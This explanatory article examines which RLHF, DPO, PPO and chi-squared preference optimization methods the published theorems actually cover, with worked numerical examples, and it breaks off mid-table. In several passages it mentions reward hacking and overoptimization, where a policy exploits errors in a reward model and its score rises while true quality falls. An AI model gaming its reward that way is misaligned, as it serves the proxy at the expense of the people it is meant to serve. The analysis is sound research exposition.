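# Alignment training methods changed so that theorems hold, and how far the proofs apply to the methods in use

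## What do these training methods do, and what can be proved about them?

A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the model using people's judgements about which responses are better. Developers apply RLHF, or one of several related methods, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Researchers have proved many results about these methods, but the proofs often cover a method slightly different from any in use.

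Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method from which several current ones descend, is an early and clear case of a theorem that applies to a different procedure from the one used. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved that expected reward never falls from one update to the next if each update is penalized for the largest change it makes to behaviour in any situation. They did not run this procedure, because the penalty that the theory requires would have made the steps "very small". Instead, they ran one that caps the average change and estimates from samples what the proof takes as known exactly. In experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, this second procedure also tended to improve steadily, but the theorem does not cover it. More than a decade later, *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026),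 a survey of theory about language models, still describes understanding as far behind engineering.

### From comparisons to a policy

Theorists treat a language model as a policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Real models choose one token at a time, but *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) argues that treating a whole response as one action is a reasonable simplification, because the model's choice of tokens is the only source of randomness as it writes the response.

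In the standard pipeline described in the RLHF Book, a public textbook, developers start with a model that already answers questions, called the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each of many prompts, they sample two responses, typically from the reference model, and ask a person which is better.

To turn such choices into numbers, most methods rely on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend only on the difference:

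$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When the gap between two responses' rewards is 0, people choose each response half the time. When the gap is 1, they choose the better response 73% of the time, and when it is 2, 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these percentages. The percentages rest on an assumption about how people choose. As Song and colleagues point out, this assumption rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). It also gives every response some chance of being chosen, so a pair on which everyone always agrees would need an infinite gap, but most of the theorems assume that rewards are bounded.

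Next the developers fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

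The last step changes the policy so that it earns a high score without moving too far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the two models' probabilities, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The first problem leads to overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

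This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response's probability is its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, rescaled by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is easy to compute when there are only two but impossible in practice for real text.

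### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. Under the solution above, the odds of A against B are the reference odds times $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model gives each response half the time and $\beta = 1$, the odds are 2.72 to 1, so the best policy gives A 73.1% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $e^{10}$, or about 22,026 to 1.

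| Reference probability of A | Penalty strength β | Best probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 73.1% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 99.995% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.7% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 99.6% |

The best policy in the first row gives the worse response more than a quarter of the time because of the KL penalty. Its average reward is 0.731 and its penalty is 0.111, for a total of 0.620. A policy that always gave A would have a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.693, leaving 0.307, which is less than the 0.5 that the reference model gets with no penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty for the same policy is a tenth as large, and always giving A is almost exactly optimal. The calculation is the same whether or not the reward is right. If the reward model has the two responses the wrong way round, the policy in the second row gives the worse one 99.995% of the time.

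### DPO, PPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the optimum for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The troublesome $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference that the Bradley-Terry model uses. What remains is a loss on the policy $\pi_\theta$ alone, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Write $q_\theta(y)$ for the ratio of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. The loss is then

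$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log q_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log q_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward-model loss with $\beta\log q_\theta$ in place of the reward. Training needs only the stored comparisons and no fresh samples. In the two-response example, given unlimited comparisons, the loss is lowest at exactly the policies in the table. In general, this agreement holds only under certain conditions, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) and other work examine.

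Proximal policy optimization (PPO) keeps the reward model and learns by trial. The model in its current state, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training then shifts the probability of each token. Write $\rho_t$ for the token's new probability divided by its old one. Write $\hat A_t$ for its advantage, an estimate of how much better things turned out than expected at that point in the text. PPO maximises

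$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

where Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, suggested $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Take a token that had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, and raising it further gains nothing. For a negative advantage the gain stops at 0.08. If a token with a negative advantage has instead become more likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the full pressure to correct the mistake remains. Clipping therefore takes away an incentive without setting a hard limit: changes that other tokens call for can still carry $\rho_t$ past 1.2.

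The evidence for clipping was experimental. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping averaged 0.82 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The best version with a KL penalty on each update averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39.

When developers train a language model with PPO, clipping compares the policy with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, a recent copy of it, while the KL penalty compares the policy with the fixed reference model and is usually subtracted from the reward. PPO also needs a value network, a second model about as large as the policy, to predict future reward. The advantage is measured relative to this prediction.

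*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value network. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response is assigned that advantage.

### Coverage and realizability

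Proofs about these methods need assumptions about the data and about the models. Coverage is the one about data: how well the training set represents the responses that a given policy would produce. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it by

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where the reference model generated the data and a smaller number is better. Consider the policy that always gives A. If the reference model gives A half the time, $C^\pi$ is 2; if it gives A 1% of the time, $C^\pi$ is 100. The practical difference is easy to see. Out of 1,000 sampled pairs, about 500 set A against B in the first case and about 20 in the second, and no other pairs carry any information about which is better.

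$C^\pi$ can be enormous for long responses. If a policy always gives one particular 100-token response, and the reference model assigns each of those tokens a probability of one half, then $C^\pi$ is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. So it matters a great deal which policies a theorem requires the data to cover. Global coverage, in the form Song and colleagues use, limits the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for every policy and every response, whereas a single-policy guarantee depends only on coverage of the policy one hopes to match.

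Realizability is the assumption that the class of models in training contains the ideal one. Suppose there are two prompts, and response A is better than the alternative by 1 on the first and worse by 1 on the second. With even reference odds and $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy gives A 73.1% of the time on the first prompt and 26.9% on the second. If every policy in the class ignores the prompt, the class cannot contain this ideal policy, and its best member gives A half the time on both prompts, however much data there is. Large networks are far more flexible, so the assumption is loosely plausible for them, but nobody checks that it holds for the exact optimum in a theorem.

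### Four kinds of theorem

Most results in this field are about whether a method converges to an optimum, how many samples it needs, whether every update is an improvement, or whether a constraint is satisfied. In all of them, "reward" means either a function that the theorem takes as given or the one that the people who labelled the data are assumed to have under the Bradley-Terry model. The proofs do not cover whether that function captures what anyone wants.

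A convergence theorem bounds the shortfall between the policies that training reaches and the best possible one. Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) proved one for a variant of PPO with two-layer networks in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*. Over $T$ rounds, the shortfall of the best policy found so far shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. Such a rate doesn't identify which round produced the best policy, so the final policy may be worse, and it doesn't give the initial size of the shortfall.

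Sample-complexity theorems are about data. For a modified DPO with a stronger penalty, Huang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and a well-chosen $\beta$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J$ is true expected reward, $\pi^*$ is any policy chosen for comparison, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, $V_{\max}$ limits the reward gaps that the policies imply, and the symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The bound is informative about how data requirements grow with the coverage coefficient. A policy with a coefficient of 100 needs fifty times as much data as one with a coefficient of 2. The bound's numerical value is less informative. If every setting of 7 billion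 16-bit parameters counts as a separate policy, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 78 billion. Even with $R_{\max} = 1$, the bound would then be vacuous (true but too loose to exclude anything) until $n$ reached the trillions. Finer ways of measuring the class can reduce the number of comparisons required. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact best policy for its objective, so it does not address optimisation.

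The TRPO result is the model for theorems about improvement at every update. It bounds from below the performance $\eta$ of the new policy:

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4 A_{\max}\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

$L$ is an estimate of the new policy's performance from the old policy's experience, $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute size, $s$ ranges over situations and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such an estimate matches true performance in value and gradient at the old policy, so it is reliable only near that policy. The bound can certify improvement only for very small updates. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it cannot certify any update with a maximum divergence above about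 0.0025, because the penalty then exceeds the largest gain that $L$ could show. By comparison, the first PPO update that Schulman and colleagues plot, on a simulated hopping robot, had a divergence of about 0.02. Language model training usually sets $\gamma = 1$, which makes the penalty infinite, so the bound needs a different form. Even where the bound guarantees improvement at every step, the improvements can shrink and the policy can stall well short of the optimum.

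Constraint theorems add a second quantity, a cost such as the rate of harmful responses, with a limit that the policy should stay within. They bound how far the expected cost can exceed the limit, either at the end of training or after each update. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) applied the trust-region approach to these problems, with a worst-case bound on how much performance one update can lose. A limit on expected cost doesn't restrict how the cost is spread across prompts. A model can meet a 1% limit by giving a harmful response to every prompt one time in a hundred, or by always giving one on 1% of prompts and never on the rest.

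## Why do proofs need the method to be changed?

A proof that a training method works usually needs a condition that the unmodified method doesn't guarantee. It may need a best estimate to exist, the loss to curve noticeably around that estimate, or an approximation made at one policy to hold at the next. Theorists secure these conditions by changing the method or what they claim about it. Most of these changes fall into six groups.

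| What changes | Typical change | Proof step that it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Add a penalty, such as one for leaving the reference model | The optimum is unique and has a formula, or large probability ratios cost enough to limit them |
| Parameters | Bound them, or project them back into an allowed set | An estimate exists, and the loss curves by at least a known amount |
| Update | Clip it, keep it small or solve it exactly | An approximation made at the old policy stays accurate at the new one |
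| Data | Draw fresh, independent samples from a known policy | Sample averages approach true averages at a known rate |
| Model returned | Keep the best round or a random one instead of the last | A bound on the average shortfall over all rounds applies to one model |
| Quantity measured | Count errors only where there are data | The theorem claims only what the data can determine |

A small example shows why the returned model has to change. Suppose the shortfalls in four rounds of training are 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Many convergence proofs bound only the average, here 0.3. The best round does at least as well as the average, and a round picked at random matches it in expectation. The last round, which a simple training run keeps, can be worse than the average, and here its shortfall is 0.5.

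A single theorem can rely on several changes, as the PPO convergence result described above relies on both projecting the weights of a neural network and reporting the best round. Some changes matter more than others to someone running the method. A new penalty, such as the chi-squared one that Huang and colleagues add to DPO, gives training a different target. A bound on the parameters may have no effect on training if it is so wide that training never reaches it, but a wide bound makes the constants in the theorem worse. Reward estimation is a simple example of this.

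### An estimate that does not exist

Suppose people compare responses A and B ten times and choose A nine times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap that makes these choices most likely is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. If they choose A all ten times, the average loss at a gap of $z$ is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which is 0.049 at a gap of 3, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. A theorem about the maximum likelihood estimate can't cover this case, because the estimate doesn't exist.

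Unanimity doesn't require an overwhelming preference. If the true gap is 2, so that people choose A 88% of the time, A still wins all ten comparisons 28% of the time. The problem is more general in preference datasets, because a pair of responses often gets only one judgement, which is automatically unanimous. A reward model flexible enough to order every pair in the data correctly can always reduce its loss by scaling up all its scores. Ordinary training stops after a limited number of steps, so the scores stay finite, but their scale depends on the step size and the stopping time as well as on the comparisons.

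*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) avoids this by restricting the reward to a linear function, $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features of the prompt and response. For a language model, these could be the outputs of its second-to-last layer. The paper also limits the length of the weight vector $\theta$ and of the feature vectors, so no reward can exceed some bound $R$ in absolute value. The loss is continuous and the allowed set of weights is closed and bounded, so a best estimate $\hat\theta$ exists.

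### What the bound costs

The proof uses the bound for a second purpose. It compares the estimate with the true weights $\theta^*$ and, leaving out constant factors, proceeds as follows.

1. The estimate minimises the loss, so its loss is no higher than that of $\theta^*$.
2. The loss curves upward everywhere by at least some amount $\kappa$. Moving a distance $D$ from $\theta^*$ therefore adds at least $\kappa D^2$ to the loss, apart from the effect of the slope at $\theta^*$.
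3. That slope is an average of $n$ independent errors with mean zero, one per comparison. Its size is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, so it can lower the loss by at most about $D\sqrt{d/n}$.
4. The increase cannot be larger than the decrease, so $\kappa D^2 \le D\sqrt{d/n}$, and $D$ is at most $\sqrt{d/n}/\kappa$.

With the probability of failure $\delta$ put back in, the result is

$$D \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{2+e^{2R}+e^{-2R}}$$

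The distance $D$ is an example of a change in the quantity measured. It is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gap over the pairs in the data, and the bound does not limit errors on other pairs.

The second step fails without a bound on rewards. The curvature of the loss at a gap $z$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is 0.25 when people are evenly split and approaches zero as their choice becomes certain. Once the model predicts that A wins 99.99% of the time, another win for A carries almost no information about whether the gap is 10 or 12. The constant $\kappa$ is the curvature at the largest gap allowed, $2R$. (The lemma as printed has $R$ in the exponents where the proof derives $2R$. The figures below follow the proof.)

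| Reward bound R | Most one-sided choice the model can express | Curvature κ | Comparisons needed, relative to R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.105 | 1 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5.3 million |
| 10 | 99.9999998% | 0.0000000021 | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |

The last column follows from the formula, in which the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows as $1/\kappa^2$. It shows the worst case, where every pair is as one-sided as the model allows. Data with many close calls would need far fewer comparisons, but the theorem must also hold for data without them.

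Keeping the bound $R$ small reduces the number of comparisons needed, but it can break realizability. If people prefer one response 99% of the time, the true reward gap between the two responses is about 4.6, and no reward function with $R$ below 2.3 can express it. Raising the bound from 1 to 2.3 requires more than 100 times as many comparisons.

Huang and colleagues face the same problem in their analysis of DPO. They clip the predicted gap inside the loss at twice the maximum reward instead of restricting the parameters. The gaps implied by the ideal policy lie within this range, so the clip never affects them, and a standard bound for maximum likelihood applies. Their guarantee still contains an exponential factor, $e^{2R_{\max}}$, because the proof has to convert an error in predicted choices into an error in rewards.

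### A good fit and a bad policy

An accurate fit on the compared pairs is not enough to choose a good response. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example of one prompt and four responses. Each response has two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. All but one of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, and the remaining one is between responses 2 and 3.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if response 2 beats response 3 |
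|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so the many comparisons between them put its estimated weight close to 0.1. The estimated weight on the first feature depends entirely on the single comparison between responses 2 and 3. Response 3 is better, but response 2 wins 27% of the time. When it does, the only evidence about that weight favors a higher value, so the estimate rises until it reaches the limit on the weights, at about 1.36 instead of −1. The estimate exists only because of the limit, which also determines its value.

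A policy that maximises the fitted reward then gives response 1, which is 1.0 worse than response 4. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help, because the extra comparisons are all between responses 1 and 2. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 however large $n$ is, and for large $n$ it is about 0.27.

Zhu and colleagues correct the method by making it pessimistic. The error bound defines a set of weights that contains the true ones with high probability. For each policy, the corrected method finds the lowest expected reward under any weights in this set, then chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest. In the example, the set includes weights that give responses 1 and 2 very low rewards, because one comparison cannot rule them out. Response 4 never appears in a comparison, but its value depends only on the second weight, which is well measured.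 With enough data, the pessimistic method chooses response 4, and the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, when the data cover the best policy, no method can in general improve on the pessimistic method's rate by more than a constant factor.

They simulated the example with 10 to 500 comparisons, with 100 runs at each size. The fitted reward became steadily more accurate on the compared pairs, but the policy that maximised it still performed poorly. The pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero. These results confirm the mathematics in the example built to illustrate it, which has four responses and no language model.

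The usual KL penalty does not prevent the mistake in this example. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their analysis gives a reason to use the penalty, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. But the penalty does not depend on how uncertain the reward is. If the reference model gives all four responses equal probability and the penalty strength is 1, the best policy under the fitted reward is still 3.9 times as likely to produce response 1 as response 4. The penalty fails here partly because the compared responses were not sampled from the reference model. If they had been, all four responses would have appeared about equally often, and more data would have corrected the mistake.

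One part of the analysis does cover a step OpenAI took when it used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a 2022 model. People ranked several responses at a time, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting these pairs also converges, again for linear rewards, though it uses the data less efficiently than fitting whole rankings.

### What a neural reward model lacks

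In practice, developers train the whole reward model, so its features change during training and its score is not linear in its parameters. The loss may then have many low points, and training may not find the lowest. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to this case by assuming limits on the reward, its gradient and its second derivative, but the extended bound contains a term that is proportional to the limit on the second derivative and does not shrink as data accumulate. If the limits on the reward, the gradient and the parameter norm are all 1, and the limit on the second derivative is only 0.1, the error bound never falls below about 1, times an unspecified constant, even with infinitely many comparisons. The rest of the bound does shrink, but it depends on $d$, which is now the number of trained parameters. For 7 billion parameters, this part stays above 1 until there are more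 than 600 billion comparisons.

The pessimistic step is also hard to carry over. It requires a set of plausible weights and a way to find the worst of them for every policy. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be directly possible with a neural network, and they point to heuristic substitutes from other areas of reinforcement learning. Three years later, a measure of uncertainty was still missing. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, observe that a standard reward model gives a score with no principled indication of how far to trust it. They propose a model that outputs a probability distribution over rewards instead, which is another change to the method.

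*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) still assumes that the fitted reward stays within a fixed range on every response the reference model can produce. Such a range always exists for a finite set of responses, so the assumption is meaningful in practice only if someone knows the range and it is small enough for the constants to be useful.

### Clipped rewards and users who disagree

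The results so far assume that a single reward function explains everyone's choices. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) drops this assumption. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and prefers one response to another with probability $\sigma(s \cdot \text{difference in utility})$, where $s$ measures how closely choices follow utilities. RLHF fits one reward function to everyone's comparisons. Its distortion is the best average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility RLHF achieves in the worst case, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

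Some distortion is unavoidable. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about $s/2$, which is 5 when $s = 10$. Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion can grow exponentially in $s$ for RLHF with a limit on KL divergence from the reference model.

Their proof uses three responses. As an example, let $s = 10$, and suppose that one user in 4,000 values response B at 1 and the other two at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. On average A is worth 0.1 and B is worth 0.00025, so A is 400 times better. Suppose also that C appears in the comparison data about 22,000 times as often as A or B. Nearly all the evidence about A and B then comes from comparisons with C, which both almost always lose. B wins about 3.0 in 10,000 of these, because of the few users who value it, and A wins about 2.5, so the fitted reward ranks B above A. If the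 reference model produces A and B equally often and C almost never, the KL limit prevents the trained model from producing C often, so RLHF shifts nearly all the probability to B.

The example depends on a large mismatch between the responses in the comparisons and those that the reference model produces. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (ICML 2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analysed RLHF with reward clipping and found that, in a representative regime, distortion grows as $s$ times a bound on the log-ratio between the two distributions, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the distributions match, distortion is proportional to $s$, which is the best possible up to a constant. Using the logarithm matters for long texts, where probability ratios can be enormous. A ratio of $2^{100}$ would make a coverage coefficient too large to be useful, but its natural logarithm is only about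 69.

The theorem requires clipping, but Oko and colleagues attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch and don't credit clipping with removing it. Clipping keeps the rewards within a finite range. Gölz and colleagues don't clip, so to be sure that the fitted rewards exist, they need every response to win at least one comparison against every other. The two papers therefore analyse different methods and make different assumptions about the data, and the better guarantee does not automatically extend to unclipped RLHF.

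Developers sometimes clip rewards, but they do it to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model, leading to overoptimization. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) lists clipping and rescaling among the existing defences. This is evidence that developers use clipping, but not that they clip to the range or at the stage of training that the distortion theorem requires. If they chose a cut-off because it stopped one policy from producing repetitive text, they have no guarantee about average utility.

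Clipping can also introduce its own error. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses clipping the log-ratios used to estimate the KL penalty. Very large log-ratios make the estimate noisy, and clipping reduces the noise. But if the cut-off is 5, a response with a log-ratio of 10 counts as 5, so training optimises a slightly different objective. More data doesn't remove the resulting bias.

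### An earlier case: Adam

Optimisation researchers have already had a dispute of this kind. Adam, introduced in 2015, is a widely used algorithm for turning gradients into parameter changes. It computes each step by dividing a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Two settings, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, control how slowly older gradients lose weight in these averages.

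Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018) showed in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* that the convergence proof in the original Adam paper was wrong. For any constant settings with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, which include the usual 0.9 and 0.999, they constructed a simple convex problem on which Adam fails to reach the optimum. The failure comes from rare, large gradients that point the right way. Adam shrinks its step when one arrives, but the gradient's effect on the running average of squares then fades, so smaller gradients in the wrong direction can outweigh it. Their modified algorithm, AMSGrad, scales its steps by the largest value the running average has reached. The divisor can then never fall, which is what the proof needs.

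The proof that Reddi and colleagues gave for the repaired method, AMSGrad, had problems too. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Phuong and Phong (2019) found that it treated settings that vary over time as if they were equal, and they supplied a corrected proof. The original proof also required $\beta_1$ to decrease during training, but Reddi and colleagues, as quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), wrote that in practice "one typically uses a constant" value, so people who switched to AMSGrad were usually not running the version in the theorem.

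*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) reports that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, despite AMSGrad's better guarantees. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues proved that Adam, with its update rule unchanged, converges on a fixed problem if $\beta_2$ is close enough to 1 and $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$. Reddi and colleagues had chosen the settings first and then built a problem on which Adam fails with those settings, whereas users tune the settings to a fixed problem. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee is weaker than the original claim, because in general Adam only gets near points where the gradient is zero, and how near depends on the noise in the gradients. According to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, Dereich and colleagues proved in 2025 that, on a class of simple quadratic problems with random data, Adam converges to the true minimum only if the data distribution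 is symmetric.

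## Can a stronger penalty for leaving the reference model prevent overoptimization?

A stronger penalty can prevent overoptimization in theory, provided that the reference model also generated the training data. In experiments it has reduced overoptimization without eliminating it, and the method that researchers tested differs from the one in the proof. The main example is χPO (chi-squared preference optimization), the modified DPO for which Huang and colleagues proved the sample-complexity bound discussed above. χPO replaces one function in the DPO loss, and the new penalty makes the policy cautious without searching a set of plausible rewards, as the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues must.

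### From DPO to χPO

DPO rests on the relation $r = \beta\log z$ plus a constant for the prompt, where $z$ is the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. To derive χPO, Huang and colleagues add another penalty to the KL one, the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(z-1)^2\big]$$

The chi-squared divergence is the coverage coefficient in another form, since $C^\pi = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$. It therefore penalizes policies that favor responses the reference model rarely produces, much more heavily than KL divergence does. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 1% has a KL divergence of 4.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 49.5. If the reference probability is 0.01%, the KL divergence only doubles, to 9.2, while the chi-squared divergence rises to about 5,000.

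At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective, so the reward minus the marginal penalty must be the same for every response to a prompt. The marginal penalty is $\beta$ times the derivative of $\tfrac12(z-1)^2 + z\log z$, which is $z + \log z$. The reward is therefore $\beta(z+\log z)$ plus a constant for the prompt. As in DPO, the constant cancels when the loss compares two responses, which leaves

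$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R_{\max}}\big[\beta\phi(z_w) - \beta\phi(z_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z$$

Here $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses, and the clip limits the difference to the range $[-2R_{\max}, 2R_{\max}]$. With $\phi(z) = \log z$ and no clip, this is the DPO loss. The clip also makes the loss flat when a pair's difference lies outside this range, so the pair has no influence on the next update, even if the model ranks the rejected response above the chosen one.

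The logarithm is necessary, although it does not strengthen the guarantee. Under a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the relation between reward and ratio then no longer holds. For example, if two responses have rewards 1 and 0, are equally likely under the reference model, and $\beta = 0.1$, the relation requires their ratios to differ by 10. But the ratios must average 1, so they can differ by at most 2. Adding the logarithm makes a solution possible, because $\log z$ falls without limit as the ratio $z$ approaches zero, and the best policy then gives the better response 99.97% of the time. Any positive weight up to 1 on the KL part gives the same guarantee.

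If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the best policy under the combined penalty raises a response's probability by at most a factor of $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$. Under the KL penalty alone, the factor can approach $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are 11 and about 22,026.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and that the reference model generated both responses in every pair independently. The class of policies $\Pi$ must contain the best policy under the combined penalty, and no policy in it may imply a reward gap larger than $V_{\max}$. Training must find the policy in the class with the lowest loss. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, for every comparison policy $\pi^*$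 at once,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \beta\, C^{\pi^*} \;+\; \frac{V_{\max}^2 e^{4R_{\max}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta\, n}$$

The term $\beta\, C^{\pi^*}$ bounds the loss from staying close to the reference model, and the term with $\beta$ in the denominator bounds the damage from overoptimization. Balancing the two gives the shorter bound discussed earlier, but the right $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which developers don't know in advance. If they choose $\beta$ without it, the bound grows in proportion to $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root. For a policy with a coefficient of 100, that makes the bound ten times looser.

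The bound contains only the coverage of $\pi^*$, so this is a single-policy guarantee. Bounds for DPO contain the largest coefficient of any policy in the class, because DPO may shift probability to any response whose reward the data don't determine. They therefore require what is known as all-policy coverage. If a response has a reference probability of $1/(2n)$, a policy that always gives it has a coefficient of $2n$, so $\sqrt{C^\pi/n}$ is about 1.4 for any $n$. For a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of one half, the same quantity is about 0.014 with 10,000 comparisons.

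The exponential factor makes the guarantee much weaker when rewards can be large.

| Maximum reward R | Chance of choosing the best response over the worst | Factor in the bound, $e^{2R}$ | Factor in the comparisons needed, $e^{4R}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.4 | 55 |
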